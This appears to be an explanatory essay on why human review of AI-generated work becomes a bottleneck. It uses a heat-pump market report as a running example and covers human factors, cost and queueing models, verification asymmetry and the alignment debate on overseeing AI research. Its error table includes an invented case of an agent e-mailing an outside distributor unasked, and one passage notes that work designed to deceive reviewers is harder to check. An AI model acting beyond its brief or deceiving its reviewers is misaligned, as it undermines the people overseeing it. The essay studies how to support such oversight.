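# Reviewing AI-generated work: why checking becomes the bottleneck, and which interfaces could make it cheaper

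## From doing the work to checking it

Reviewing AI-generated work means deciding whether to accept, correct or reject something an AI system has made, such as a report, a contract, a design or a computer program. AI systems now produce such work in minutes, but the people responsible for it read no faster than before. The gap is widest with agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet to carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. Two older fields are relevant to this problem, human-computer interaction, which studies how people use software, and human factors research, which has long studied people who monitor automated machinery.

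Suppose the sales director of a heat pump manufacturer asks an agent for a report on the Polish market because her board will vote that afternoon on opening an office in Warsaw. Ten minutes later she has 12,000 words, with tables, a forecast to 2031 and a recommendation to go ahead. The prose is fluent and the layout is clean, but she did not see which websites the agent opened, which figures it dropped, or where it chose between conflicting sources. She must decide before the meeting whether to send the report.

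### From operator to supervisor

If the director had put the report together herself, she would have checked much of it without meaning to. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes a statistics program in which the user draws a line on the screen from a column of data to a graph, and the plot appears. If it is the wrong plot, the user erases the line and draws another. In the paper's example, the program fits one straight line through points that fall into two clusters, and anyone looking at the plot can see that each cluster needs its own analysis. Someone who receives only the result gets the slope of the fitted line, which gives no hint of the clusters. In the heat-pump report, the same mistake might be a single average price for what are really two markets, new houses and old ones.

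In *Intent by Discovery*, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen describes how the user's role changes from operator to supervisor. With command-based software, including anything operated by menus and icons, the user and the computer take turns, and the user inspects and corrects the intermediate product at every step. With an agent, the user states the result she wants and the system works out the procedure. Nielsen points out that users of older software often knew what had happened because they had carried out each step, and that they lose this knowledge when an agent does the work. He also compares long AI runs to the batch processing of early computing, when people submitted a whole job and waited for the result. But batch users had at least written out the steps, while someone using an agent has written only a request.

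An AI agent can do a long stretch of work without anyone seeing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses this length as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours a human expert would need, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Nielsen (2026), in *2026 AI and UX Predictions*, gives 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. Nielsen counts only 5 tasks that long out of 228.

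METR has since added tasks to the set. Some would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

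A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents typically finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a reviewer receives about two days of human work well before two days are up. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can score, unlike a market report. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar and leaves out reliability. This matters for review because somebody has to find out which half of the attempts failed. Success rates in everyday use are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, and 35% of those of four to eight hours. OpenAI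 was measuring its own product, and both figures had roughly doubled or better since March.

### Norman's two gulfs

Two terms, both most closely associated with Donald Norman, who co-wrote the 1985 paper on direct manipulation, explain which part of the director's work has become easier. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a user wants and the commands a system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the system displays and what the user wanted, which the user crosses by working out whether the goal has been reached.

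Hutchins and colleagues illustrate the second gulf with a water tank. A user wants to control how fast the water rises, but the only meter shows the current level, so she has to remember earlier readings and work out the rate in her head. The display contains all the information she needs, but in the wrong form. If a second meter showed the rate, she would no longer have to calculate it.

AI greatly narrows the gulf of execution. The director typed a paragraph where she would once have searched trade statistics, built tables and drafted chapters. But people who cannot put a request into words gain little from a system that depends on written prompts. Nielsen observes that writing descriptive prose is harder than reading it, and that literacy research classes about half the population of rich countries such as the United States and Germany as low-literacy users.

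The director still has to cross the gulf of evaluation. When she built reports by hand, she crossed it dozens of times, with a short crossing for each table or search result. Now she crosses it once, at the end, when she has to judge whether the sales figures are right, whether anything important is missing and whether the recommendation follows from the evidence. Like the meter that shows only the level, the 12,000 words leave her to work out the answers herself. In one respect she is worse off than the person at the tank. That person's display held everything needed for the calculation, but the report omits some of what she needs, such as the sources that the agent read and set aside.

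Nielsen concludes that designers should judge AI products by their "evaluability", meaning how quickly and accurately a user can tell whether the output meets the goal. The 1985 paper had already suggested that the general remedy is to change the display to fit the user's question, but that a display made for one question works badly for others.

### What automation left to the operator

Factory workers and pilots moved from doing the work to checking it decades before office workers did. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes what happened to the people who ran industrial processes once machines took over the control. Bainbridge wrote that designers may regard human operators as unreliable and try to replace them with machines, yet still leave them whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators also have to monitor whether the automatic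 system is working properly, and call for help or take over when it is not.

People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies going back to 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. A classic way to make operators pay attention was to have them log the readings, but this did not work well because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

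Bainbridge's more serious objection is that the operator who monitors an automatic controller has been given "an impossible task". The plant installs the controller because it does the job better than he does, and then asks him to check it. If it takes more factors into account and works faster than he does, he cannot follow its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, and for that he needs some idea of what the right decisions would have been.

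An operator who ran the plant by hand had already formed that idea while working. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Skill also fades when people do not use it. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the experience of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with the computer's help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their load.

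Not all of this applies to documents. A report doesn't change while the director is reading it, so the director can take a break and reread a chapter without missing anything. The half-hour limit applies to people watching a nearly static display for a rare event, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a limit on careful reading.

The problem of knowledge carries over almost unchanged. An analyst who had spent three weeks on the Polish market would remember which figure was shaky and which source had seemed too optimistic. The director, who gets the agent's work ten minutes after requesting it, has no such memories because she didn't do the work. Bainbridge argued that if a person in a control room must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even where other methods would be more efficient. Applied to agents,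 that would mean giving up some of the time they save.

### Verification and evaluation

From here on, "review" means everything a person does to decide whether to accept, correct or reject a piece of AI output. One part of review is verification, which means checking whether a particular claim, step or requirement holds. For example, a reviewer might check whether Polish heat-pump sales in 2025 reached the number in the table, or whether the forecast runs to 2031, as the director asked. Another part is evaluation, which means judging whether the whole output is good and fit for its purpose. Norman uses "evaluation" more broadly, and his gulf of evaluation covers both of these.

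A report can be accurate without being useful. Suppose that every figure in the heat-pump report matches a sound source and every calculation is correct. The report recommends an office in Warsaw because the market there is growing, but it doesn't address whether a newcomer could take any sales from the firms already there, which is what the board needs to know. A reviewer who checked every line would find no errors, and the report would still be useless to the board. A different report might have a wrong date in an appendix and still give the board what it needs.

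METR has some measured evidence of this gap, though from other kinds of task. It found that agents perform substantially worse when people score their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. For the November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations and asked its own researchers to rate them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful.

Reviewers also have no answer key to check against. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people in real workplaces may disagree about whether a task was done well. Two competent sales directors could read the same report, agree on every number and still disagree about whether it is fit for the board. They would have to resolve this by discussing what the board wants, since more source links would not settle it.

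### What a reviewer looks for

Five kinds of error matter in review, and they differ in how much of the evidence for them is on the page. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of error | Example in the heat-pump report | What brings it to light |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The sales figure for 2025 is twice the true one | The original source, or a reader who already knows the figure |
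| Omission | A subsidy for buyers ends next year, and the report does not mention it | Knowledge of the market from outside the report |
| Contradiction | Annual growth is 6% in the summary and 9% in the fourth chapter | The page alone |
| Misread brief | The company sells to factories, and the report covers private homes | The page, read beside the original request |
| Action beyond what was asked | The agent e-mailed a Polish distributor to ask for prices | A record of what the agent did |

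Only the contradiction can be found from the text alone, and the reader must still remember the first number when she reaches the second, many pages later. The wrong sales figure looks just like the correct ones around it in the table. Nothing in the text shows that the subsidy is missing, so the director will notice only if she already knows about it, and a director who knows the Polish market that well has less need of the report.

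Whether the agent misread the brief depends partly on how good the brief was. Nielsen argues that a usable request states at least the outcome, the constraints on acceptable behaviour and the limits on what the system may do. His example, a request to plan a trip to Chicago, doesn't specify the budget, which meetings cannot move, or whether the system may buy tickets or only prepare options. If the director never mentioned that her company sells to factories, the agent could reasonably write a report on private homes, and she shares the blame for it.

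The same holds for the e-mail to the distributor, if she set no limit on contacting outsiders. Her company may mind a lot, since a competitor could now learn its plans. She will not find the e-mail by reading the 12,000 words more carefully, because they could be identical if the agent had never sent it.

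## What a review costs, and why cheaper generation does not lower it

Nielsen argues for judging interfaces by evaluability because "execution is cheap, but evaluation becomes the bottleneck". This claim rests on four premises: a draft costs only as much as the computing that produces it, and computing keeps getting cheaper; people review at human speed; somebody has to review a draft before anyone uses it; and few people know enough to do so. If all four are true, an organisation gets finished work only as fast as its reviewers can approve it, and a faster agent only adds to the drafts waiting for review.

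*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the argument to the whole economy. In its theoretical model, the cost of automating work falls exponentially, but the cost of verifying that work can't fall as fast because of human biology. People's capacity to verify therefore becomes the limit on growth.

### Costing the market report

A person spends time on an AI draft in four ways:

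human time = briefing + reading + (claims × time per check) + (wrong claims × time per fix)

Every number used here for the heat-pump report is an assumption, except the reading speed. The director takes 20 minutes to write her request. The report makes 150 claims that she could check, such as a sales figure or the date of a new rule. Each check takes 2 minutes, because she has to open the source and find the right passage. Twelve claims turn out to be wrong, and she needs 5 minutes to correct each one. An analyst would take 960 minutes, or two eight-hour days, to write the same report by hand and check it. That is quick for 12,000 words and assumes the analyst already knows the market.

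Adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute on average, according to *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. At that speed, 12,000 words take about 50 minutes. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they would take 40 to 69 minutes.

| Case | Briefing | Reading | Checking | Fixing | Total minutes | Compared with 960 by hand |
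|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 20 | 50 | 300 | 60 | 430 | 2.2 times faster |
| The report appears instantly | 20 | 50 | 300 | 60 | 430 | 2.2 times faster |
| The report has no errors, but the director checks it anyway | 20 | 50 | 300 | 0 | 370 | 2.6 times faster |
| Each check takes 1 minute | 20 | 50 | 150 | 60 | 280 | 3.4 times faster |
| Each check takes 6 minutes | 20 | 50 | 900 | 60 | 1,030 | 7% slower |

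The agent's ten minutes do not count towards the total, since the director can do something else while she waits. An agent that delivered instantly would let her start ten minutes earlier but save her no work. If the report reached her at 9:00 a.m. and she worked without a break, she would finish at 3:50 p.m., which may be too late for a board that votes that afternoon.

Checking takes up 300 of the 430 minutes, so the total depends mostly on the time per check. Each extra minute per claim adds two and a half hours. At about five and a half minutes per claim, the AI draft takes as long as the handwritten report, and beyond that it takes longer. Two minutes per claim may be optimistic. According to *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), a professional fact-checker might spend several hours or days on one claim. Checking misinformation is harder than comparing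 a number with a table, but a single claim that took the director six hours would nearly double her total.

The formula also leaves out anything that isn't a claim on the page, such as the missing subsidy and the e-mail to the distributor. The director has to use the 50 minutes of reading to judge whether the report suits the board as well, and she may well need longer.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much a job speeds up when only part of it runs faster. If a fraction *p* of the job runs *s* times faster, the whole job runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the gain approaches 1 / (1 − *p*), so the rest of the job caps the gain. In the director's case, 430 of the original 960 minutes (45%) remain, which gives a gain of about 1 / 0.45, or 2.2 times.

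The comparison with Amdahl's law is inexact because his slow steps were part of the job from the start, while much of the director's checking is new work. An analyst who copies a figure from a trade table does not have to look it up again, but a director reviewing an AI draft does. This added work can make using an AI draft slower than doing the job by hand, which cannot happen under Amdahl's formula if the machine only gets faster.

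The cap also depends heavily on how long the job takes by hand, so review matters most where it is long relative to the original work. If an analyst needed three working weeks, or 7,200 minutes, the same 430 minutes would be a gain of almost 17 times.

Estimates based on professional tasks suggest a cap of the same order as the director's. *GDPval* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of such tasks, describes an expert who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the job by hand if nothing works. In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Lijo (2026) uses the average times from that work. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a draft, which GPT-5 writes in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every draft were acceptable, the expert would finish only 3.6 times faster, or 3.7 times faster if generation were instant.

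OpenAI said models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's own time. Lijo estimates the gain from one try with GPT-5 at between 1.1 and 3.6 times, depending on how much work a failed draft needs. Graders took 109 minutes, and someone who has to sign off a report may need longer.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compares recorded times on 220 of these tasks. Experts who used AI took about 23% less time on average than experts working alone, including time spent on prompting, waiting, review and correction. That makes them about 1.3 times faster, near the bottom of Lijo's range.

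### Objections to the premises

**A draft costs only the computing.** Zeinali and colleagues' figures imply a running cost of about $2 a task for GLM 5.2, the model that produced the most valuable work in their tests. In *18 Predictions for 2026*, Nielsen expected people to give better AI bigger jobs, causing a shortage in which vendors ration their best models through higher prices, usage limits and queues. Even at ten times the current price, a task would cost only $20, far less than seven hours of a director's time. A shortage could delay the draft or limit the director to a weaker model, but it would not shorten the review.

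**People review at human speed.** MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* describes the time a person needs to check AI work as fixed by biology. This is roughly true of reading, though reading speed varies. *The Myth of Normal Reading* points out that people read differently for different purposes, and that the average speed is 212 words a minute on one well-known test and around 300 on another. Brysbaert cites an older estimate of 450 for skimming. At that speed the director would save 23 minutes out of 430, but she would take in less.

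The 2 minutes per check depend much less on biology. The director spends most of that time opening a document, searching for a passage and working out whether two numbers refer to the same thing. If a link took her straight to the right row of the right table, she might need only 20 seconds. At that rate, all 150 checks would take 50 minutes, and the total would fall from 430 to 180 minutes. The argument is weakest here because it treats checking time as a human limit, when that time depends largely on how the work reaches the reviewer. Ease of checking also varies with the kind of task, and MIT Sloan notes that firms have so far adopted AI mostly where they can check its output quickly.

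**Somebody has to review the draft before anyone uses it.** People often skip this step. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by GoTo and Workplace Intelligence in which 43% of employees admitted to having used AI-generated content they suspected was poor or wrong. Skipping a check isn't always a mistake. Suppose the director checks only 30 of the 150 claims, chosen at random. Her total drops to 142 minutes, but she can expect to miss nine or ten of the twelve wrong claims. She has saved 288 minutes, or 30 minutes for each escaped error, meaning each mistake still in the report after she accepts it. The shortcut saves time overall if fixing an escaped error later takes less than half an hour.

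It will usually cost more for a report that goes to a board. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee to the government for a 237-page report that contained apparent AI errors, including citations of papers that do not exist. Fahn and Li recount the case in an essay on AI in organisations. They observe that the report's broad conclusions may have been defensible, but that the errors still led to repair work and lost trust.

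Lijo calculates the error rate below which checking stops being worthwhile. His example assumes that a reviewer takes 5 minutes on average to find an existing error and 10 minutes to repair it, and that a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking is then worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. An agent could become that reliable, but to be 95% confident that it had, its user would first have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

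Unlike a faster agent, a more accurate one does reduce the time spent on review. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the true error rate spends about 12 minutes on a draft when one in ten is faulty, and less than 1 minute when one in a hundred is. Because she checks less when the agent is more accurate, the same 0.85% of drafts go out with an error in both cases. Lijo derives this result from an assumption about how quickly people find errors, and he has not tested it on people. Under other assumptions, the share of drafts that go out with an error does not stay constant.

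**Few people can do the reviewing.** Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe organisations where people with no expertise in a subject use AI to produce a 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, then send it to an expert who spends hours on it. They estimate that the writer of a document once did about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now swapped. They made this estimate after holding an industry panel for business students, and did not measure the shares.

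But a firm can move people into reviewing. An analyst who no longer has to write reports can spend her two days briefing agents and checking their drafts. On the assumed numbers, she would finish 2.2 reports instead of one, though review would still limit her output. The harder problem comes later, because companies that automate entry-level work may lose the people who would have become their next experts, as MIT Sloan warns. Tate and Yang add that the juniors who replace exhausted reviewers tend to trust AI output and approve it quickly.

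### Why queues grow so quickly

A reviewer can have enough hours in the week for all her work and still keep people waiting a long time, because reports arrive irregularly, some take longer than others, and she cannot use a quiet day to review reports that have not arrived yet. In the simplest queueing model, one reviewer handles reports that arrive at random moments and take random amounts of time to review. If her load is the share of her time spent reviewing, the average wait before she starts on a report is load / (1 − load) times the average review time. That is 4 average review times at 80% load (0.8 / 0.2) and 19 at 95% (0.95 / 0.05).

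Suppose a colleague of the director's reviews reports like hers full-time. Each report takes 410 minutes to read, check and fix, so the colleague can review almost six in a 40-hour week. If an average of 4.7 reports arrive each week, her load is 80% and each report waits about three and a half working days. If 5.6 arrive, her load is 95% and the wait is more than 16 working days. Less than one extra report a week adds nearly 13 days to the wait. If reports arrive faster than she can review them, the queue keeps growing.

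An extra report takes the person who wants it only a 20-minute briefing, so requests can push reviewers towards that point. Near that point, small savings in checking time matter more than they seem to. If the reviewer could check each claim in 1 minute instead of 2, the same 5.6 reports a week would take up only 60% of her time, and the average wait would fall from 16 days to less than one.

Real waits may be shorter than the model's. If all reviews took the same time, the model's average wait would be half as long, and people stop asking for reports when they know they will wait three weeks. Reviewers also hurry when they cannot keep up. Tate and Yang report that some "let it go", which shortens the queue but lets more errors through, so a manager who looked only at waiting times might miss the problem.

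### The evaluation tax and the price of length

Fahn and Li use the term "evaluation tax" to describe how a firm must shift scarce attention from producing work to verifying it when drafts become cheap but their truth stays uncertain until someone checks them. They do not give a way to measure the tax. Here the term means the human time spent reviewing AI output, which does not fall when generation gets cheaper. For the director, this is 350 minutes, with 50 for reading and 300 for checking.

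The person who saves time by using AI is often not the one who spends time reviewing the result. Terrible Software (2026), a blog, describes an engineer who writes documents faster with AI, while everyone who has to read them loses the hours he saves. The team as a whole becomes slower even though each member is faster. This is one person's observation, without figures, but simple arithmetic shows how it can happen. If the director forwards the full report to ten board members and all of them read it, they spend about 500 minutes in total, more than she spent on the whole job. A 3,000-word version would take them about 126 minutes.

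Long papers used to take more work to write as well as to read. In *The cost of AI Over-Gloss*, Gureckis recalls the typewriter era of academic publishing, when keeping a sentence meant retyping a page and a colleague could put great effort into drawing one scatter plot. Authors included what mattered because everything else was too much work. AI can add another table in a few seconds, so a careful paper may now have a 60-page appendix that hardly anyone can get through. Gureckis is describing good work by conscientious people, so carelessness is not the only cause.

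An agent can write 12,000 words about as easily as 3,000. Suppose the shorter report makes 40 claims, of which 3 are wrong. The director would need 128 minutes instead of 430, including the briefing. On these numbers, asking for the shorter report is the easiest improvement available to her, provided that the agent cuts padding and not the evidence she needs. If it cuts a warning about the subsidy, she saves checking time but the report now has an omission, which is harder to find than a wrong claim.

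Fahn and Li point out that a document's length, polish and coherence used to signal the effort behind it, though imperfectly, which helped readers spot weak work early. Now that a fluent report takes almost no effort to produce, a busy reader can no longer use its appearance to decide how closely to check it.

### The Review Paradox

In January 2026 Nielsen made a stronger claim, which he calls the Review Paradox, that people often find it "cognitively harder" to judge the quality of AI work than to do the work themselves. He expected this to lead to "review fatigue", in which people approve agents' work without real oversight because checking it takes more effort than the agent saved them. He offers no data for either point.

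The GDPval tasks are evidence against the claim that checking work is harder than producing it, if harder means slower. A review took 109 minutes on average and the job itself took 404, so checking took about a quarter as long as producing. The experts in Zeinali and colleagues' comparison also saved time even after reviewing and correcting the AI's work, which would be unlikely if checking usually took longer than doing the work. But these averages can hide many tasks on which using the AI draft took longer, and neither comparison establishes that the reviewers found every error.

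The survey in Fortune doesn't directly support Nielsen, because the employees were comparing the review of AI-generated work with the review of human work. Although 77% said that AI-generated work takes more time to review, a person can find an AI report slower to check than a colleague's and still check it in far less time than she would need to write it. The answers are also based on the employees' impressions rather than measured times.

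Nielsen wrote "cognitively harder", which need not mean slower. Half an hour spent reconstructing why an agent preferred one forecast to another may be more tiring than an afternoon of routine drafting. Timing studies can't show whether it is, and Nielsen does not say how he would measure it. As a claim about time, the paradox holds in the director's case only if each check takes her more than about 6 minutes, because reading and checking alone would then exceed the 960 minutes the job takes by hand. She could easily need that long if the report named its sources without linking to them, or if the sources were in Polish and she could not read them.

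## When checking is easier than making

Nielsen's Review Paradox conflicts with a common claim in computer science, that verifying a solution is easier than finding one. For some problems, verifying is vastly easier. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but anyone given them can multiply them and compare the result with the product in a split second.

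A sudoku works the same way on a smaller scale. To check a completed grid, a person confirms that it matches the printed clues and that each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Checking those 27 groups of 9 cells takes 243 glances. A puzzle with 51 empty cells can be filled in 9⁵¹ ways, a 49-digit number. A good solver rules out nearly all of these without trying them, but still has to search.

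### Certificates

Computer scientists group such problems into a class called NP. It contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. For the question "Does this sudoku have a solution?", the certificate is a completed grid. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Checking an *n* × *n* grid takes about 3*n*² steps, or about 30,000 for a 100 × 100 grid. The number of ways to fill the grid grows exponentially.

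Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. Even if they are right, that doesn't mean checking is easier in general. NP includes only problems whose answers are easy to check, so we can't use it to estimate how many everyday tasks are like that.

The definition also covers only "yes" answers. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but for very large grids there may be no short proof that a puzzle has none. Reviewers face a similar imbalance. Once someone points out a wrong sales figure in the heat-pump report, the director can confirm the error in a couple of minutes, but no single passage can prove that the report is free of errors.

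Mathematical proofs are certificates too, and how easily they can be checked depends on how the author writes them. In a formal language such as Lean, the author spells out the argument so fully that a program can check whether each step follows from the ones before. In ordinary prose, mathematicians skip steps and expect the reader to fill them in. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a flaw in it.

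### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei uses the term "asymmetry of verification" for the difference in effort between solving a task and checking the answer. His *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) includes cases where checking takes as much work as solving, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

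According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training an AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is because in reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Without reliable scores, the model has little to learn from. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable for this purpose. The table applies them to four kinds of output; the entries are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

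| Wei's condition | Sorting function | Contract | Interface design | Five-year strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | On whether a clause is present, but less on whether it is adequate | On whether users can finish a task, but less on taste | No, because people disagree about goals and risk |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | Hours of reading | Days of watching users | Years |
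| Many solutions can go through checks at once | Thousands | A program can look for standard clauses, but a lawyer must judge them | Each version needs its own users | A company can follow only one |
| The result of the check tracks real quality | Closely, if the tests are thorough | Loosely, because a bad clause may never lead to a dispute | Fairly well with enough users | Poorly, because a recession can sink a good plan |
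| Solutions can be ranked finely | By tests passed and by speed | Roughly | By success rates and times | Only by later results |

Even checking the sorting function takes some care. If a tester gives it the list 3, 1, 2, she has to check that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input. If she checks only the order, a function that always returns an empty list will pass. Even if she checks both, a function that deletes repeated values will pass unless one of her test lists contains a repeat. Each test takes a fraction of a second but covers only one list, and the function has to work on every list.

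Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check. But he also observes that it would be difficult for a hard-to-check benchmark to become popular. That leaves few such benchmarks for comparison, and he doesn't measure the proportionality claimed in the law.

His conditions also describe what a training program needs, which is different from what a reviewer needs. A training program must score thousands of attempts in seconds. The director has one report and one afternoon, so she doesn't need to check many solutions at once or rank them finely. She mostly needs a clear standard, a check she can finish that afternoon, and a result she can trust. If the law is even roughly right, though, agents will improve fastest at work that was already easy to check, and a growing share of the work left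 for people to review will be hard to check.

### What makes checking hard

A contract with no limit on the supplier's liability can read well from beginning to end. To notice the omission, a reviewer needs to know that such contracts usually contain a limit. A checklist helps because it replaces one vague question ("Is anything missing?") with many specific ones, such as whether the contract limits liability. It won't include whatever is peculiar to this deal, so the reviewer still needs to understand the deal.

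Some qualities appear only in use. A designer can inspect a screen for small text or a missing button, but she has to watch people use it to learn whether they understand it. A strategy is even harder to check, because the company has to wait years for the result and never finds out what would have happened under another plan. A reviewer who must approve the strategy today can check its figures and reasoning, but she can only predict whether it will succeed.

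Reviewers may also lack the expertise or equipment to check the work. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, gives the example of nutritional supplements in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Supplements often contain less of the active ingredient than the maker claims, but buyers would need a laboratory to find out, and low-quality products flood the market. Similarly, a director who can't read Polish can't check a Polish source without help, even if the answer is on its first page.

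Fluent prose makes it harder to tell which claims need checking. An analyst who was unsure of a figure might have written "roughly" or left a gap in the table, and the director would have known where to look. An agent can state a guess as confidently as a well-sourced figure, so the director loses that clue, even though each check is no harder than before.

### The debate among alignment researchers

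Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and some of them hope to have AI do much of this research while people check it. They disagree about whether checking the research is generally easier than doing it. They call this checking "evaluation" or "verification", more or less interchangeably.

Leike thinks checking work is easier than making it. His best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Despite this short review time, separate committees judging the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Chance accounts for a good part of that agreement. Assuming each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, they would agree 62.5% of the time even if they chose at random. Two committees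 can also agree because they missed the same mistake. The figures still support Leike's narrower point that 12 hours of reading can extract real information about work that took months.

He also argues from ordinary employment. A company can't spend as long judging an employee's work as the employee spends doing it. If quick judgements were uninformative, promotions and dismissals would be close to random, and companies that skipped performance reviews would outcompete those that did them.

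Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agrees, citing experience in research and development. People can recognise that a physical theory explains the known observations even if they could not have invented it. Someone who delegates work can also refuse anything too obscure to check and ask for a clearer version. Help finding possible errors makes review easier still. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike notes that people are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but can much more easily judge whether a bug flagged by a second model is real.

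John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is badly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he gives the examples of his keyboard, desk and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any one of them in depth, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He bought them anyway because he didn't know what to look for. Other buyers don't know either, so manufacturers have little reason to fix the flaws. He expects delegated alignment research to have similar problems, because the people delegating it don't know what they want or which details matter.

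The discussion under Wentworth's essay extends this to cases where nobody can write down the test. A shopper has no formula for checking whether a refrigerator is the best by her own long-term values, so choosing one isn't an NP problem. Someone who outsources part of an app could in principle have a program verify the code, but describing the desired behaviour precisely enough may take as much work as writing the code.

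One reply to Wentworth is that a mediocre refrigerator is still much better than one he could build. Hidden flaws show that buyers check badly, but checking can still be far easier than making. Much of the disagreement arises because Leike and Christiano compare the effort of checking with the effort of doing the work, whereas Wentworth asks whether people check well enough to get what they need. The director could review her report in less than half the time it would take to write, as assumed in the cost model, and still approve a plan that ignores the end of the subsidy.

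How much that matters depends on how much harm a missed flaw does and whether the reviewer knows she is unsure. A commenter on the essay distinguishes outputs a reviewer knows she can't judge, which she can send back, from outputs she confidently misjudges, which get through. The commenter expects a good reviewer to make such mistakes rarely, but Wentworth's examples of household goods involve this kind of mistake, and neither Wentworth nor the commenter has counted how often it happens.

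Leike notes exceptions to the rule that checking is easier than making. Writing one's own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine, and work designed to deceive the reviewer may be much harder to check than honest work. He leaves open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer can't run it, and suggests that rewriting the code may sometimes be quicker than finding a hidden flaw.

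By 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic and was more optimistic about alignment overall. But in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that his team spent much of 2025 on supervising AI at "hard fuzzy tasks", meaning difficult work without a clear standard of success, and didn't get far. He also notes that current methods depend on people being able to read and understand what models produce.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

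Mathematics ought to be the easiest field to review, since a correct proof is enough to establish its result. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If reviewers spent 12 hours on each manuscript, the total in Leike's conference example, they would need almost 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. Major proofs often take experts far longer to check, sometimes months or years.

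Lean can do part of this work. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. If Lean accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, unless the checking software has a fault. A mathematician then doesn't have to search the proof for errors such as a wrong sign, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

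She does have to read the statement. Suppose a model claims to have proved the twin prime conjecture, the unproved claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The formal version states that above any number there are two different primes, *p* and *q*, for which *p* − *q* is at most 2. A hurried reader might miss that nothing requires *p* to be the larger prime. If *p* is smaller, the difference is negative and the condition always holds, so the statement follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept the proof of this statement, but it wouldn't prove the conjecture.

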